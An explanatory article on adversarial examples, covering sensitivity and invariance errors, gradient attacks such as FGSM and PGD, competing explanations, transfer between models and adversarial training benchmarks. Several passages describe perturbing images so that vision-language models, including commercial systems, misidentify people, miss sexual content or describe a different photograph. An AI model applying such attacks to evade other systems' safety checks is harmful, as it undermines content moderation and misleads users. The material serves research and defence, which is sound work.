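# Adversarial examples and the gap between how an input looks and what it is

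## How an input can look like one thing and be another

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a file, one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, virus scanners and software that recognises road signs all work this way. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs, but someone can often make them fail by deliberately altering an input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers had already demonstrated the problem on spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025).

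The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern, computed from the network, that changed each of the numbers making up the image by .007, roughly one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

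What a picture resembles, what it is, and what label a classifier gives it are three separate questions. The altered picture closely resembles the original photograph and is still a picture of a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". In daily life people rarely need to separate the first two questions, because something that looks exactly like a panda usually is one. But their answers can also differ, as when a thief's copy of a bank's login page matches the real page in every pixel.

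### Labels, distances and budgets

To make these questions precise, we use x for an input, f(x) for the label that the classifier f assigns to it, and O(x) for its true label, meaning what the input really is for the task at hand. The O stands for "oracle", the usual term for whatever determines the true label from outside the classifier. For the panda photograph, the oracle is human judgement.

Some inputs have no sensible label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the oracle return a "garbage class", written ⊥. Most classifiers have no such option. When Goodfellow and his co-authors showed GoogLeNet the faint pattern by itself, which looks like coloured noise to a person, the network's top label was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.

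A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input. Adding a perturbation δ to an input x gives the changed input x' = x + δ. Researchers normally cap the size of δ, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would then be correct. The cap is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it requires a way to measure how far x' is from x.

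*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances in common use. We can show how they differ with a four-pixel greyscale image, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Change | New image | Maximum change | Euclidean distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
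| Brighten the first pixel by 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Turn the first pixel white | (1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The maximum-change distance (L∞) is the largest change to any one pixel. The Euclidean distance (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the first row, this is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = √0.04 = 0.2. The changed-pixel count (L0) is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much.

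The choice of distance determines which changes the attacker may make. A maximum-change budget of 0.1 permits only the first change in the table, while a budget of one pixel permits only the other two. A Euclidean budget of 0.2 permits the first two and treats them as equally large, although one is an even brightening and the other a single odd dot. The same small change to every value also produces a larger Euclidean distance in a larger image. If an image has a million values and each moves by 0.007, the distance is 7, whereas turning one black pixel white gives a distance of only 1. The panda's perturbation is also a tiny change spread across the whole image.

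Papers on images often state the maximum-change budget as a fraction of 255, the number of brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A budget of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to four steps, or 1.6% of the full range. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of the three distances perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. This gap later causes serious trouble for defences.

### Two kinds of error

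If we change an input x that the classifier labels correctly (f(x) = O(x)) into x' within the budget, two things can go wrong.

- **Sensitivity adversarial example:** f(x') ≠ f(x), while O(x') = O(x). The classifier's label changes and the true label does not.
- **Invariance adversarial example:** f(x') = f(x), while O(x') ≠ O(x) and O(x') ≠ ⊥. The true label changes to another real label and the classifier's does not.

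The panda is a sensitivity example. To create an example of the other kind, Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Classifiers trained to withstand small changes still labelled it a 3.

Many researchers leave out the requirement that O(x') = O(x) and rely on the budget to guarantee it. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". But if the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a classifier that correctly changes its answer will count as having been fooled. Some papers state the requirement explicitly. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which concerns software that locates and scores objects in medical scans, writes h(x) for what a human perceives and requires h(x) to stay the same after the change.

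Putting the two labels side by side gives four cases.

| | True label O stays the same | True label O changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's label f stays the same** | Correct. A smudged 3 is still labelled 3. | Invariance error. A 3 redrawn as a 5 is still labelled 3. |
| **Classifier's label f changes** | Sensitivity error. A faintly speckled 3 is labelled 8. | Correct if the new labels match: a 3 redrawn as a 5 is labelled 5. Still wrong if they differ: it is labelled 8. |

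The bottom-right cell shows that checking whether a classifier's answer changed isn't enough. When the correct label changes, the answer has to change to the new correct label. Tramèr and colleagues' broadest definition of an adversarial example covers every failure in the table, since it requires only that someone created x' and that f(x') ≠ O(x'). They note that this definition is hard to work with because checking it always requires the oracle.

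The two errors are also less separate than the table suggests. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced invariance-based examples, points out that the same faulty input can count as either error, depending on the starting image. Take an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels 3. If it was made from a correctly labelled 5, it is a sensitivity error, because the label changed while the digit stayed a 5. If it was made from a correctly labelled 3, it is an invariance error, because the digit changed while the label stayed the same. When the size of the change is limited, often only one of those starting images is close enough to count.

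The distinction is still useful because it separates two faults in a classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change "nuisance" if it leaves the true label alone and "semantic" if it alters the label. They found that the same networks responded too much to nuisance changes and too little to semantic ones.

Saying that an input looks like one thing but "describes a different entity" can mean two things. In a sensitivity error, the model's answer changes to a different entity even though the picture still shows the original one. In an invariance error, the picture now shows a different entity, but the model's answer stays the same.

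Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences instead of picking a label from a list, so an altered picture can change part of their description and leave the rest intact. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs so that the model Qwen3-VL would describe a different photograph chosen in advance. They counted a success only if the model named the new object as the main one, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was there. At a budget of 4/255, 38.2% of image pairs passed. At 2/255, the model confirmed the new object's presence in 35.0% of pairs, but only 8.7% met all three criteria. In one successful case, the photograph showed a dog on sunlit stone steps, and the model described a tabby cat lying on the same steps.

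### What settles the true label

None of these definitions can be applied without an oracle, and what serves as the oracle depends on the kind of input.

Human judgement determines a photograph's true label. People can disagree, so researchers need a rule for deciding when that label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues showed each altered digit to several people and treated the true label as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on the same new one. Asking people is also expensive, which is one reason so much research instead uses a distance budget, a limit on how far the input may be altered, and assumes that the label stays the same within it.

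A program's true label depends on what the program does when it runs. Two files can differ in thousands of bytes and behave identically. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that keeping the perturbation small may not matter for malware (harmful software). The attacker needs a file that keeps its harmful behaviour but that the detector labels harmless.

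Whether a web page is genuine depends on who operates it, so a scammer's perfect copy of a bank's login page is still a fake. People can't reliably label such a page by its appearance, because the copy is designed to mislead them.

The true label of a sentence depends on its meaning. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by one short word but have opposite meanings, while two sentences with hardly a word in common can mean the same thing. A word also cannot be shifted by .007, as a pixel value can. According to NIST, a main difficulty in attacking language software is that text comes in separate units and the altered version has to preserve the meaning. Network traffic and phishing data present a related difficulty, because methods borrowed from images tend to produce sets of numbers that no real object could have.

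### The attacker

How worrying an adversarial example is depends on what the attacker could know and do. Security researchers call assumptions about the attacker a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including how it was built and trained. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, and can at most submit inputs and look at the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Goodfellow and his co-authors used a white-box attack on GoogLeNet, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also used one with their dog and cat. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but a sensible one for testing. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker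 knows how the defence works, just as cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret.

Keeping a model private is not much protection, because a perturbation made for one model often works on another. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a method about a decade old to make perturbations with publicly available image models. They then tried them on commercial systems whose inner workings they did not know, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In tests that aimed to make the systems misidentify people or miss sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

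An attacker's capabilities are which parts of the input they can change, and by how much. Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel, while someone targeting a car's camera usually doesn't, but can put stickers on a road sign, as researchers have done. A malware author can rewrite much of a file as long as it still works.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which is harder. Often only one kind of mistake is useful to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants a harmful file to pass as harmless and has little use for the reverse. In most of the attacks on commercial systems, the answer had to serve the attacker's purpose and the picture had to look ordinary to the user, who then had no hint that the answer concerned a different image.

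All this makes success rates hard to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that such rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when the budget was large. The higher rate doesn't show that Granite is weaker than Qwen3-VL, for which the rate was 38.2%, because the budgets and the tests of success were different.

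Classifiers also make many mistakes without an attacker. An unaltered photograph that gets the wrong label also satisfies f(x) ≠ O(x), but no attacker caused the error, and NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy from the study of attacks. This is why the definitions above start from a correctly labelled input. As Carlini and Wagner observe, if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label doesn't need to change the input in the other 20% of cases.

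Accidents and attacks also differ in how easily testing finds them. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half were still classified correctly. Deliberate distortions roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker doesn't sample at random and may find it quickly. Testing with attacks is therefore useful even to people who have no particular enemy in mind, because if a capable attacker tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance either.

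## Small changes that alter the classifier's answer but not the meaning

Random noise is less likely to change the classifier's answer than a much fainter pattern computed to do so, because the effect depends on the direction of the change, meaning which pixels get brighter and which get darker. An attacker who can see inside the model can calculate a damaging direction with little more computation than the model needs to label the picture.

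### Finding the direction

A neural network turns pixel values into a score for each label through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, written together as θ. Training uses a loss function, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network's answer for image x is when the correct label is y. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label with high confidence, and large when it gives another label a higher score. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

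An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient, ∇ₓJ, a list with one number per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, so a negative number means that darkening the pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass, so the attacker doesn't have to test the pixels one by one.

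Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (3.0, −0.5, 0.1), and each pixel may move by at most 0.01. The attacker brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and brightens the third, each by the full 0.01. The loss rises by about 0.01 × (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.036. Only the sign of each number affects the choice, because under a maximum-change budget moving one pixel leaves no less room for moving the others. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method:

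x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

They used it to make the panda pattern and also tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits at this budget because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

The one-step method relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide further away. A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent (PGD), central to both attack and defence:

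xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.02, a pixel that starts at 0.50 goes to 0.52, then to 0.54, and the projection moves it back to 0.53. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

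No one can check every image within the budget, so PGD might miss some that raise the loss much more. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on each of five test images from 100,000 random starting points. For each test image, the runs ended at widely separated images, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. Their experiments don't rule out a rare, much more damaging image that gradients don't lead to.

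### Why many tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive or negative:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. To raise the score, the attacker increases the inputs that have positive weights and decreases those that have negative weights. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, so all 10,000 changes together add 2.0.

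Now suppose someone changes every input by 0.01 but picks the signs at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical size of the net change (its standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. This is a hundred times smaller than when all the changes push the score the same way, although the two perturbations are equally large by all three usual distances.

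If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, a score of +1 means 73% confidence in the first label. The coordinated change can take the score to −1, which lowers that confidence to 27%. The random change typically shifts the confidence by no more than half a percentage point.

In general, the coordinated change moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect of random signs grows only with the square root of n. With a million inputs and weights of the same size, the coordinated change would move the score by 200 and random signs would move it by 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The sign method, which is the strongest possible attack on a linear model, raised the error rate to 99%.

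### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear classifiers, are close enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Designers build networks largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because this makes them easier to train. A common example is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged.

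To test the idea, they gradually changed an image of a handwritten 4 in the direction given by the sign method and recorded the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of sizes of change. This counted against an earlier suspicion that adversarial examples occurred only in rare, scattered pockets of the space of images. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near patterns it has learned. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly to new images.

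*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the sign method's direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The explanation is therefore not literally true, but a looser version is still possible, because a score can change slope many times between the two images and still fall steadily. Neither version explains why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns.

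Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the weakness to the network's last layer, which is usually a linear classifier applied to features computed by the earlier layers. Wang replaced this layer with a rule that picks the class whose typical features are nearest to the input's. Under a very small perturbation, the standard network's accuracy collapsed while the modified network's stayed high, although neither was trained to resist attacks. But the less sensitive rule is also worse at telling similar classes apart.

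### Are the faint patterns real evidence?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many perturbations work because they alter patterns that do predict the label. For example, photographs of cats and dogs might differ in some faint texture that people never notice. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use that texture as readily as ears or a tail.

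Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature g is any number g(x) computed from the image x, shifted so that its average is zero. It is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average, which means that the feature is positively correlated with the correct label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

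The decisive experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on this set, then test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

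To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet when the researchers chose the new labels at random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will misclassify real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The networks must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs.

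In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with substantial resistance, so the choice of data alone can make a large difference.

This is strong evidence that useful, non-robust features exist, but it doesn't show that they account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features and from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one trained network.

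It is also unclear what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are broadly useful. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

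### Do networks store too many features in too little space?

A more recent explanation is that networks represent more features than they can keep fully separate. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and a feature such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but if most features are absent from most images, it can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps cause little trouble on ordinary images, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, so that their small effects on one target feature add up, as the small changes did in the linear classifier.

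Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when each feature was rarer in the data, so changing the rarity changed the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Training networks to withstand attacks also reduced their superposition.

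The evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate a network's internal activity into individual features. These reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less overlap between features. Images altered by PGD also activated about 2.8 times as many features in the network's final stage as unaltered images did. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes such a network harder to fool, or how much of the problem it causes. Some results in the toy models also remain unexplained. Vulnerability dipped when features shared a dimension in opposite-pointing pairs, and the attack-trained networks were often more resistant than their level of superposition would predict.

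These explanations are partly compatible. The linear arithmetic explains how tiny changes accumulate, whether across pixels or across overlapping features. The explanations differ more sharply on where the weakness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to predictive but fragile patterns in the data, while Gorton and Lewis attribute it to the limited room inside the network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the "mislabelled" images were informative because the perturbations contained overlapping mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. For now, the relabelling experiment is the firmest result because it changed real training images and measured the effect on real test images, though it does not rule out other causes.

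### Why examples made for one model fool another

Two networks with different designs and different training images often make the same mistake on the same altered picture, which would be unlikely if each network had its own random flaws.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar things. Networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that raises one network's loss tends to raise the others' too. An inexact match is enough if the direction still raises the second model's loss and the allowed change is large enough. The researchers made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a simple linear-style classifier and an RBF network. When the deep network and the linear-style classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.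 For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the idea that shared linear behaviour is part of the cause but not all of it.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the "mislabelled" images made with one ResNet-50 network. They predicted that the designs that learned most from those images would be the most likely to pick up the same features as ResNet-50, and so would be fooled most often by its adversarial examples. The results matched this prediction.

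The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes how Papernot and colleagues (2017) used transfer to attack image classifiers hosted by commercial cloud services. They trained a substitute model on each target's answers, then used the substitute's gradients to create adversarial images. The targets misclassified up to 84% of these images.

### Training against the attack

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout its training and teaching it the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum-maximum problem:

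min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the training data. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on each image. The outer part represents the defender, who looks for weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images with their original labels. Those labels are only right if the perturbations haven't changed what the images show, and this training can also make a network insensitive to changes that matter.

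If the true worst-case loss were close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network. But projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss the worst perturbation, so low loss during training is evidence of resistance, not proof.

Training on random noise does little to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network mislabelled 89.4% of sign-method examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training with the sign method. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate on sign-method examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. As in the linear case, random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them rarely gives the network a difficult example. The network trained with the sign method was still highly confident in its mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

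The defence takes much more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation. With a three-step attack, every training update takes roughly four times as much computation. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) all used three-step attacks, and three of them trained for 300 passes through the data. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose standard test has 1,000 classes. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary images correctly.

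### How robust the best classifiers are

Researchers compare defences on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up to track real progress. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after all four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The top entries as of July 2026 were as follows.

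| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed per pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy of the top entry | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| The same model on unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The top CIFAR-10 model therefore labels about 18 in every 100 test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly after an attacker changes each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. The accuracy scores under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. They also depend on the assumption that every altered image keeps its true label, which isn't always so.

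Both records date from 2024 and use *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. The newest models on the leaderboard are also from 2024. Earlier progress was faster. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% in 2017, against a weaker set of attacks, and a 2021 model reached 66.56% on the leaderboard.

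The leaderboard only accepts models that generally have usable gradients, don't use randomness, and don't run an optimisation procedure each time they label an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make the gradient hard to follow without removing the errors. A higher score obtained under other rules is therefore not directly comparable to those on the leaderboard.

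Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, and the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, because both models in every ImageNet pair had the same design, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 pairs were only approximate matches. Some loss is expected under Ilyas and colleagues' account, because a network that stops using fragile features also loses real evidence about the label. But they note that in some problems a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

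Resistance to small, deliberate changes also doesn't guarantee resistance to natural ones. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

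## Changes in meaning that the classifier ignores

A classifier should ignore most changes to a picture. A photograph of a goose should get the same label whether the goose faces left or right, in sun or in shade. An invariance error occurs when the classifier also ignores a change that makes a different label correct.

An ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image to 1,000 scores, one per class, and then to a single label. Many of its parts lose information on the way. A ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −5 into zero. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two images produce the same numbers throughout one stage of such a network, no later stage can recover the difference.

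### Inputs that share an output

The set of all inputs for which a function gives the same output is called a pre-image. Jacobsen and colleagues define three for a network F and a starting image x:

- the images that produce the same numbers as x at a chosen inner layer
- the images that get the same score as x for every class
- the images that get the same label as x

Each set lies inside the next, so matching all the scores is harder than matching the label. An invariance adversarial example is any image in one of these sets whose true label differs from x's.

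The sets are large because changes can cancel out. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient was (3.0, −0.5, 0.1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and brightening the second by 0.06 lowers it by the same amount, so together they leave it almost unchanged. With 150,528 input numbers and only 1,000 scores, at least 149,528 independent directions of small change leave every score almost unaltered. Many of those directions are harmless, but any that alter what the picture shows are a problem.

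A classifier can be highly accurate on test data and still ignore changes that alter the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, in a space with many dimensions. Suppose there are a hundred coordinates, and the classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last one. A single coordinate rarely contributes much to the distance, so this rule can label every test point correctly. But changing only that coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's label. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues in which trained networks had the same fault: they learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant coordinates and still had nearly perfect accuracy.

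### Recombining two pictures

Ordinary networks make it hard to examine the information that doesn't affect the label, so Jacobsen and colleagues built a network entirely from reversible steps. It turns an image into as many numbers as went in, and running it backwards recovers the image. The label depends only on 1,000 of these output numbers, the class scores z_s. The rest are called z_n.

On ImageNet this network mislabelled 29.5% of test images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18, two widely used ordinary networks. It was therefore a competitive classifier for its time. The experiment had four steps:

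1. Run image A through the network and keep its scores.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its leftover numbers.
3. Join A's scores to B's leftovers and run the network backwards to get a new image, x' = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).
4. Look at the new image.

The new image must get A's scores because the network is reversible, but nobody knew in advance how it would look. If the leftovers held only incidental details such as pose and lighting, it should still have shown A's object. Instead it looked like B, sometimes with coloured blotches, even though all 1,000 outputs exactly matched A's. Jacobsen and colleagues could pair the content of almost any image with any set of scores.

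The researchers judged the content by looking at the pictures and did not run a formal test with viewers. A measurement on handwritten digits supports the same conclusion without relying on human judgment. They trained a separate classifier to read the digit from the unused numbers alone, and it was wrong on 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores. The unused numbers therefore identified the digit at least as well as the ones that determined the label.

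### Ordinary networks

Reversible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a standard ResNet-152. Because it can't run backwards, they had to search for matching images. They started from one picture and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its 1,000 scores as close as possible to those of a different picture. The scores matched only approximately, but ResNet-152 failed in the same way as the reversible network.

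One objection to this check is that a picture that looks like a dog but has the classifier scores of a goose could be a dog photograph with a faint adversarial pattern, in which case the classifier has made an ordinary sensitivity error.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the move that lay along the gradient, which would have changed the network's confidence, and added a small correction to keep the confidence high. A ResNet-50 classified every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence, including the last one, which looks like a terrier.

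They repeated this with about 1,000 starting images and five targets for each. The largest difference in any value between the final image and the target photograph averaged only about 12 brightness steps, so these images are also sensitivity examples of the target. The network's confidence in the starting class averaged 96% along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image, whereas the median confidence fell almost to zero along the equivalent line to an ordinary targeted adversarial example. The "goose" region therefore extends continuously from real geese to pictures that look like terriers, and it extends similarly towards other classes. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer, whose design differs considerably from ResNet's.

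Current vision-language models also leave visual information unused. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question asked about and measured how much the model's answer shifted. Across six models and three sets of test questions, the blur made almost no difference on 40–97% of samples. For 83 such samples, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image-processing stage. It distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but the models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of these samples.

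Blurred pictures are weaker evidence of invariance errors than the recombined pictures. Blurring removes detail without adding another object, so the correct answer may stay the same. Recognising that a picture is blurred also doesn't require the lost detail.

### Why training leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. For each image, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Any feature that reliably identifies the label can bring the loss close to zero, and using a second feature that identifies the same label would then barely reduce it further.

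Mutual information, written I(y; z), measures how much knowing a feature z tells us about the label y. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If a small mark in every image gives away the digit, the mark supplies all 3.3 bits. The digit's shape also supplies about 3.3 bits, but it adds no information about the label for someone who has already seen the mark.

The reversible network loses nothing, so its scores and leftovers together contain all the information that the image x holds about the label. We can split that total in two ways:

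I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information about y that the leftovers add once the scores are known. Cross-entropy training raises I(y; z_s). When that reaches its maximum, the leftovers add nothing new, but I(y; z_n) can still be as high as 3.3 bits, and nothing in the loss reduces it.

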